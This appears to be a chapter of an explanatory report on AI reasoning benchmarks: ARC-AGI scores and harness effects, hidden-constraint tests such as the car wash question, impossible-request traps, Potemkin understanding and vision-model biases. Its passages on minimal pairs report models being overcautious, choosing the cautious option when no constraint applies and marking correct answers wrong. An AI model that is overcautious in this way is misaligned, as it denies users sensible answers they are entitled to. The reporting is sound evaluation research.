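Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, as the ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to a new grid.

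An invented puzzle shows what this involves. In the first pair of grids, a large, square grey ring turns red and a small, solid grey bar turns blue. The rule could be that large shapes turn red, or square ones, or ones with a hole. In the next pair, a small crooked ring turns red and a large solid square turns blue, so only the rule about holes still fits. The solver then gets a new grid with a complete ring, a solid block and a ring with one cell missing from its side. The broken ring doesn't enclose anything, so the solver should paint it blue like the block.

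A person can solve these puzzles without having read anything. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects hold together and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and its two or three examples are far too few for the kind of statistical learning normally used to train language models.

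### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

People find the original puzzles easy and take an average of about 30 seconds on each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest, reports that two people who took the test scored 97% and 98%. That is a very small sample, but early AI systems scored so much lower that its size hardly matters. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations.

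Language models did even worse. Their scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a comment by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Models grew much larger and learned far more facts over those four years, so the small gain was good evidence that knowledge alone didn't help.

Progress sped up in late 2024. In that year's contest, systems that adjusted their own weights on each puzzle's examples before answering reached 53.5%. In December, OpenAI's o3, which wrote long reasoning text, scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still thought it could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. Models that answered without reasoning text were still doing badly on ARC-AGI-1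 in March 2026.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but uses rules with several steps. People need about five minutes per puzzle. More than 400 people without training tried the puzzles, and at least two of them solved each puzzle. The best contest entry that year scored 24%. By December, ARC Prize had recorded 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that repeatedly revised its own answers.

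A year later, models had little room left to improve on these tests. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Ten entries have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so they may all be failing the same one or two puzzles.

These scores don't necessarily show that models learn new rules quickly. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to green and magenta, matching the test's colour code. The foundation took this as a strong sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. A company could also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. A model with that much practice might already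 know most of the rules it would meet, so its score would reflect skill as Chollet defines it.

### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly in response to this problem. It consists of 135 small games that a studio within the foundation designed from scratch. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the coloured shapes are, what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

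The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. They are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. The foundation published only 25 of them and designed the 110 private ones to be harder and use different mechanics. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, called the "semi-private" set.

To measure how well people do, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Participants received at least $115 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had much more reason to concentrate than the app users who answered the car wash question between rounds of a mobile game.

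The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. The foundation revised or dropped games that didn't meet this standard, so the figure is 100% by design and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. On the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of these games solved it, while only two of 14 solved another.

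### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, because a player who understands a game needs fewer than one who tries everything. For each level that a model completes:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the human baseline number of actions, and a is the number the model used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25%. If it took 100, it would score 1%, but the official test stops a model at five times the human baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

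The foundation changed the baseline soon after launch. At first, h was the number of actions used by the second-best human player on that level, but in one game a lucky early choice could decide who used the fewest actions. By 20 April the baseline was the median number of actions among players who completed the level, and a model could score up to 115% on one level to make up for a weaker score on another. The foundation says that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

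Even the new baseline is demanding, because the median for each level excludes people who got stuck on it. A score of 100% means playing every level about as efficiently as a typical person who finished it. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. In a game with six levels, completing only the first level at human efficiency is worth about 5%. A model that did only this, in one game out of ten, would score about 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

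On 3 September, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gave two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the "provider adapter", which also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
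| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

All these scores are for the semi-private games. The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article about the results the foundation announced on 4 December. The foundation's own table doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but a score so far above 81.2% presumably comes from the adapter.

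In the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

Only actions in the game count, however. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves, while the foundation asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but its run at maximum effort cost about $315 per game, compared with about $13 per attempt for a human tester.

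Many smaller or cheaper models are still far behind on the games, including some that do well on the grid puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scores 96.5% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on those in ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89%, 61.3% and 2.8% on the same three tests.

### Was it understanding or memory?

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 had puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, attributes the score to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

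The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game takes at least 4,096 characters, one per cell. The model could therefore look back at no more than about 42 pictures, though some levels take a person 50 actions.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that retained the reasoning and one that summarised old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the foundation later found a similarly large effect with Astra.

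This is strong evidence that part of the gap was due to memory. The same model took both tests, and the human testers never had their train of thought wiped after each move. Other attempts to help models keep track of a game also had large effects. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Their harness had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan.

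Astra's scores at different reasoning settings also fit the memory explanation. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% with reasoning set to low, possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. In the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

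But memory can't be the whole explanation. The standard harness limited both Opus 4.6 in March and Fable 5.2 in November, yet the best score under those limits rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. Newer models may partly have learned to write themselves better notes, but that requires recognising what matters in an unfamiliar game, which is hard to call memory alone. TNW makes a related point about the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, but in the standard harness the score still rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

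A harness can also supply some of the understanding. Before launch, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the others. A harness from Duke University let the model search its own history by writing code. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, the one that only two of 14 people had solved. Zeng and colleagues' harness gave the models instructions for studying a game, while people had to work out how to do that themselves. It also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

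According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings that any customer can use. The foundation now publishes scores for both harnesses, but still thinks a truly general system should manage with the standard one.

OpenAI published the effect of its two settings for Sol but not for GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.4%. The most useful missing experiment is to test GPT-5.5 with those settings. If its score rose to 30% or 40%, memory would explain most of the early gap. If it stayed near zero, the models of early 2026 probably lacked the ability to work out unfamiliar rules. On present evidence, memory explains most of the difference between Astra's two scores, while much of the progress since March came from better models.

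### The notation Astra invented

In the standard harness, Astra developed its own shorthand for taking notes on each game, which the foundation found denser and more precise than other models' notes. In a game with arms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms, and the order of the steps matters. It also listed the coordinates to click for each operation, such as (49,18) to rotate. In a different game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction.

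These notes amount to a written world model of the game. They probably affected how Astra played, because the standard harness gave it no other way to carry its ideas from one move to the next. We can't tell from the notes whether the network internally represents the game in a similar way.

When the foundation gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes. When it met combat and moving patrols, it added a program for each, and it used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to what Chollet's test was meant to require, although the human players had no computer to help them.

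### What the foundation does not conclude

The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone, but it does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and it had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each game also has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. Running a business or choosing a research problem has none of these features.

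Part of the success may also come from practice. The private games differ from the public ones, so a model can't have memorised their solutions from public sources. But a company could train a model on large numbers of invented games, as it could with grid puzzles, which would give the model more relevant experience than the test is designed for. People also have experience of video games, but not of millions of them.

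In the results of 4 December, specialised systems scored well without the leading commercial models. ARC Prize's contest rules require entries to run without internet access, which excludes models such as GPT and Claude. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier, and that Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million weights, tiny by the standards of language models, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A fair amount of skill at these puzzles therefore evidently requires very little general knowledge.

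The best models can now learn the rules of games they haven't seen, using fewer actions than most people who finish them. This makes the old suspicion that AI can't learn a new rule from little experience very hard to defend as a general claim. The foundation is turning to a different ability. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether a system can come up with new ideas where applying known ones isn't enough.

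## Experiments that change one fact

Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, the car wash question has no new rules to work out. The hard part is noticing which known fact matters. AI researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 while trying to express the effects of actions in formal logic. A program can't infer from the rule that painting a block changes its colour that the block stays where it was. It needs another rule for that, and more rules for everything else that painting doesn't change. Philosophers later extended the name to the wider question of how anyone picks out the few facts that matter from the many they know. Jo considers the car wash question a clean modern example because the answer depends on the car's location, which the question doesn't state.

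A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it defaults to driving as the safer answer to any question of this type. Changing the purpose of the trip can distinguish the two. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model whose answer depends on needing the car there should switch to "walk", while one that always defaults to driving will still answer "drive". *The Model Says Walk*, by Yubo Li of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, uses comparisons of this kind.

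### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This let them read off the exact probability that a model gives to each answer. They placed the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and calculated a score for each:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

The score is positive when the model prefers walking. The comparison case was a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If the models treated the car's presence as a requirement, the car wash score would be negative at every distance.

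Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away, in all six wordings of the question. But the need for the car did have some effect. At 10 metres, it cut Qwen3-32B's odds in favour of walking by a factor of 33, from about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop (a score of 8.4) to about 130 to 1 for the car wash (a score of 4.9). The model switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

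All seven models showed this pattern. The two curves had similar shapes, with a correlation of at least 0.80, and the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. The models therefore weighed the constraint against the short distance, when the constraint alone should have determined the answer.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose to drive in all six wordings. Li and colleagues conclude that it was right because it started with little preference for walking. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it favoured walking by odds of only about 2.5 to 1, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to change its answer.

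A curve that falls with distance doesn't by itself show poor reasoning. A person who knows that the car must be there might still be surer about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres, because at 100 kilometres the distance is also a reason to drive. Six models' scores were on the wrong side of zero at short distances, which is stronger evidence of poor reasoning. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the scores reflect their immediate answers and not what they might have concluded after reasoning.

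### The constraints that models miss most often

Li and colleagues then wrote 500 prompts about everyday choices and gave each one ten times to 14 models, which could answer freely. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden constraint rules out the tempting option. The researchers sorted these constraints into five kinds.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
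| Procedural | The store is closed at that time | 81.7% |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% of them right, GPT-5.4 got 60.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that had passed the car wash test, got 31.7%, which supports the view that it had passed for the wrong reason.

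The strength of the tempting detail also affected accuracy. For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote versions in which the detail was strong, medium or weak, such as a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% on the strong versions, 76.1% on the medium ones and 84.3% on the weak ones.

The models did worse on 141 prompts rewritten to remove the constraint, with 73.9% accuracy. This suggests that some of their correct answers came from a habit of choosing the cautious option, but the rewrites changed too much to prove it. For instance, a question about washing a car before a road trip became one about picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two versions of a question also differed in length by ten words on average.

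### A hundred minimal pairs

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 *minimal pairs*, each with two versions that differ in one fact that reverses the right answer. One pair changes only a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version. In July 2026 the researchers gave every version to each of ten models seven times.

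Two proportions describe the results. The first, pA, is how often a model picks the constraint-respecting answer when the constraint applies (the "active" version). The other, pR, is how often it picks the same answer after the researchers have removed the constraint. *Selectivity* is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

Balanced accuracy is the average share of correct answers across the two versions:

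balanced accuracy = (pA + (1 − pR)) ÷ 2 = (1 + S) ÷ 2

A model that answered "drive" to every question would score 100% on the usual kind of test, which includes only questions where the constraint applies. But its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cautious (imaginary) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 50.0% |
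| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 93.8% |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 70.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would come first on the usual test. But it chose the cautious answer 18% of the time when there was no longer a reason to, so it ranks fourth out of ten on selectivity. These errors were concentrated in 19 scenarios, where it usually gave the cautious answer to both versions.

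All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, except for presence constraints. GPT-5.4 respected only 47% of the presence constraints that applied and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respected all of them. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

A model can also over-apply a constraint when it grades other models' answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 96 correct answers to versions without the constraint, and gave it a note describing the constraint from the other version. It marked 95 of them wrong. Without the note, it marked all 96 correct.

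Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, but the human score is inflated because the same raters' judgements decided which pairs entered the set. The rule that four out of five must agree guaranteed them a selectivity of at least 0.6, so a fair comparison would need new raters.

Selectivity also counts both kinds of error equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving somewhere within walking distance wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash means the car doesn't get washed. Too much caution can still be costly, for example if a chatbot sends people to an expensive office for a certified copy when an ordinary photocopy would do.

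### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Wu and colleagues used SaliTrap, their collection of impossible requests, to test whether models act on the problems they notice. The 12 models avoided between 8.8% (MiniMax-M2.7) and 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the traps.

In one request, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel, 8 kilograms at a time, at 8 yuan a trip. The user asks for the number of trips and the total cost. A model that only does the arithmetic will answer 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out through the bottom of the funnel.

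Many models calculated without objecting, as even Opus 4.7 did on 31.1% of the requests. Some pointed out the problem early and then produced the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of all requests, Kimi-K2 on 42.4%, and Opus 4.7 on 13.5%. A test that recorded only passes and failures would not distinguish a model that overlooks the hole in the funnel from one that mentions it and keeps calculating.

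Models also did worse on requests with more numbers. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the numbers lead models to calculate. But they did not add numbers to otherwise identical requests, so the requests with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways.

SaliTrap has no matching set of possible requests, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, so a model that labeled every request impossible would get a perfect score, just as a model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test. This makes any improvement harder to interpret, but it doesn't cast doubt on the low scores, since excessive caution would have raised them.

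### Can a better prompt fix it?

Two studies found that a few lines of instructions helped a great deal, while the paired test found almost no benefit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question in all 20 trials. Jo then told it to set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in its answer, a format from job interview advice known as STAR. With this instruction, the model chose to drive in 17 of 20 trials. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and in terms of the person in the three failures.

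The effect did not carry over to a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to drive in all 100 trials with the same short STAR prompt. When Jo placed the STAR instructions inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model chose to drive in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Jo attributes this to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps and ended by recommending driving. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so we can't tell how much STAR contributed to its perfect score.

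Wu and colleagues also got large gains by telling two models to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible. GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%. Two other prompts produced gains of 18 to 22 percentage points.

All of these improvements were on questions where a constraint applied, so a prompt that made a model more cautious about everything could produce them too. Li and colleagues therefore tested three prompts on four models, using both versions of their minimal pairs. They told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt reliably improved selectivity, which rose by 0.041 when DeepSeek R1 broke the goal into steps. The estimated effect was negative for six combinations.

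A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious answer far more often where no constraint applied, and selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model's score on the active versions hardly changed, so the usual test would not have shown the fall in selectivity.

Part of the disagreement comes from the models' different starting scores. Jo's model started at 0%, and Wu and colleagues' two models started at 13% and 26%. The four models in the paired test already respected 87% to 100% of the constraints that applied, so no prompt could have raised that figure by 30 points.

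But GPT-5.4 still had some room to improve, since it missed 8.4% of the constraints. Every one it missed was a presence constraint like the one in the car wash question. None of the three prompts recovered more than about half a percentage point, even though breaking a goal into steps is close to what STAR requires.

The answer format may also have mattered. Li and colleagues asked models to put their choice on the first line of the reply, and Jo's second study suggests that answering first can cancel the benefit of a prompt that works by making the model reason first. DeepSeek R1, the only model that improved, writes reasoning text before its reply. GPT-OSS-120B does too, but the same prompt lowered its selectivity by 0.056, so the answer format can't fully explain the results.

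There is good evidence so far that prompts can help some models catch more real obstacles, but not that they can do this without causing more false alarms. An experiment could settle the question by running the successful prompts on matched possible and impossible requests, such as carrying water in a ladle and in a slotted spoon, and letting the models reason before they answer.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

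*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar gap between knowing a concept and using it. The paper argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write faulty haikus. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can therefore show whether a person understands the concept.

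A model might misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, and so answer the keystone questions correctly without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then produced words that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the words rhymed, it answered correctly that they didn't.

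The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could recognise examples of the concept, write new ones, and edit a text to make the text fit or not fit the concept. They report "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

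Recognising an example is a yes-or-no question, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1. The models got about 27.5% of those questions wrong. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates, which would put the errors in writing and editing at about 20%. That appears to be a mistake, because Mancoridis and colleagues state that they doubled only the error rate for recognising examples. The models failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

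The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. They give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but hand-picked examples can't show how often people would fail. The critic guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models. That is plausible for recognising examples but less so for writing them, since many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write a line of iambic pentameter.

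In another of the researchers' tests, a model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then later judged whether it fitted the concept. This test needs no human baseline because it compares the model with itself. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which writes reasoning text, did so less than 2% of the time. Most of today's models also write reasoning text, so this inconsistency may be much rarer in them.

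In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded the answers. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked its answer wrong. o3-mini did much worse on this test, misjudging about a third of the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such error as a misunderstanding, but a teacher who understands a subject can also mark an answer wrongly, so the test can't show whether a model misunderstood the concept or made a mistake in applying it.

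### Absent or unused knowledge

A model that lacks a fact and a model that fails to use it can give the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by revisiting cases where a model had noticed that a request was impossible but complied anyway. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the central action was possible. The four models they tested then answered correctly in 90% to 96% of cases, and the researchers concluded that the misleading task had suppressed knowledge the models already had.

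This conclusion is sound for the cases Wu and colleagues tested, but those were the easiest ones, since the models had already mentioned the problem. Such cases made up only 16% of DeepSeek R1's answers. In another 60%, the model had raised no objection, and the researchers did not repeat those questions. DeepSeek R1 very probably knows that a funnel has a hole in it, but this experiment doesn't show it.

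Li and colleagues provide broader evidence with minimal pairs, in which they added a clause stating the obstacle, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry. The share of constraints respected rose from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout and from 87% to 98% for GPT-OSS-120B. An irrelevant clause about the couch's light grey cover made almost no difference. The models could evidently act on a constraint once someone pointed it out, although the clause also supplied the fact itself.

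World knowledge can also fail to influence how a model reads a sentence. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used ambiguous Turkish sentences such as one about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. Either person could have run away, but the fashion model is more likely to have done so. Other sentences made the opposite reading more plausible. Changing which reading was more plausible shifted people's choices by 38.9 percentage points. For three small or medium-sized language models, the shifts were 0 points, 10 points, and 20 points in the wrong direction. Each model saw only 10 or 20 sentences of each kind, so the last two figures could be due to chance. Karakaş suspects that the language models have the knowledge but don't apply it reliably, though the study did not ask them directly who was more likely to run.

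For everyday constraints like the car wash one, the better explanation is that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, since Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected itself once Jo asked how the car would get washed. This is harder to say of the concepts Mancoridis and colleagues tested, because reciting a definition may not amount to knowing the concept. Over-applying a constraint is a different problem, because the model uses knowledge that doesn't apply, as when Opus 4.6 treats a lamp like a couch.

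Giving a model more facts may not do much to stop it from missing constraints. In one of Jo's conditions, the prompt included the facts that the user was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was in the driveway, but Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. Li and colleagues' clause about the heavy couch made the obstacle plain, whereas here the model had to infer it from the facts in the user's profile.

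## Tests of seeing

A model may get a picture question wrong because it failed to use a relevant fact it had, as with the car wash, or because it never received the fact. Most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were errors of visual perception, so it matters which of these causes is more common.

### How a picture reaches the language model

In most models, a picture passes through two networks, a vision encoder and then a language model. The encoder turns small squares of the picture into vectors. Developers usually train it on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption have similar vectors. A small link called the projection layer converts the encoder's vectors into the form that the language model uses for its tokens.

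Detail can get lost at each stage. Captions rarely mention the exact gap between two objects, so training does little to make the encoder record it. The projection layer may then lose some of what the encoder did record. Even if the detail reaches the language model, the model may base its answer on text about similar scenes from its training data.

In many models, the encoder also finishes processing the image before the question has any influence, an arrangement researchers call late fusion. A person who is asked whether two circles touch looks at the place where they might touch, but a late-fusion encoder produces the same vectors whatever the question is.

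The encoder is often tiny compared with the rest of the model. *Kimi K3*, a model card from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 401 million weights for the encoder and 2.8 trillion for the whole model. Some developers now train on pictures and text together from an early stage. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, describes training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed pictures and text, and argues that adding vision to a finished language model leaves either its vision or its language ability weaker.

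### Touching circles and crossing lines

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, July 2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models on seven tasks with simple drawings, such as deciding whether two circles touched, counting how often two lines crossed, and naming the circled letter in a word. The models averaged 58%, where random guessing would score 24%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

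The models were right about the two circles 87% of the time and about the crossing lines 57% of the time. GPT-4o sometimes went wrong even when the gap between the circles was as wide as their radius. The researchers expected people to score 100% but reported no measured human scores. Their expectation is reasonable for most of the drawings, though in the smallest pictures the narrowest gap was less than three pixels wide.

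Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted overlapping circles correctly 66% of the time and separate circles 100% of the time, so it could count and had understood the question. Enlarging the pictures helped much less than moving the shapes apart.

All four models could usually count five overlapping circles, but with six or more, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time. The Olympic logo, which has five overlapping circles, must have appeared many times in its training data.

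### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of error in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used an image generator to make realistic pictures of 91 animals and then add a leg to each, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They checked the pictures by hand and asked five leading models to count the legs.

The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures. On the animals with an extra leg, they were right 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their answers gave the usual number of legs. GPT-5, which the researchers added later, scored 4.8%.

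Knowing how many legs animals usually have can make a model miscount them in a picture. Suppose that what the model detects is 1,000 times more likely if the animal has five legs than if it has four. If only one animal picture in a million shows five legs, four is still the better guess, by 1,000 to 1. Relying on the usual number is sensible for ordinary photographs, where what looks like a fifth leg is nearly always a shadow or part of another animal behind the first. It fails on pictures that someone has deliberately altered, and a model that didn't know the usual number would not make this mistake.

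Vo and colleagues found further signs of this across seven kinds of subject, including logos, flags and chessboards. Removing the background, a clue to the subject, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes, lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

They also argue that larger models are more biased because they know more. Among the Qwen2.5-VL models, the large version gave the expected answer 68% of the time and the small one 53%. But the paper's figures for another family, Molmo, show the reverse, with 24% for the large version and 33% for the small one. Molmo's developers trained it to point at things in pictures, so training seems to matter at least as much as size.

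People also know how many legs a dog has. The researchers showed 78 people pictures of animals, half of them altered to change the number of legs, for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. With two seconds, people counted the legs correctly in 94% of the altered pictures. With 0.2 seconds, they were correct only 50% of the time and gave the animal's usual number 34% of the time. People also seem to rely on expectation when they can't see well, but they usually count correctly when they can look for longer.

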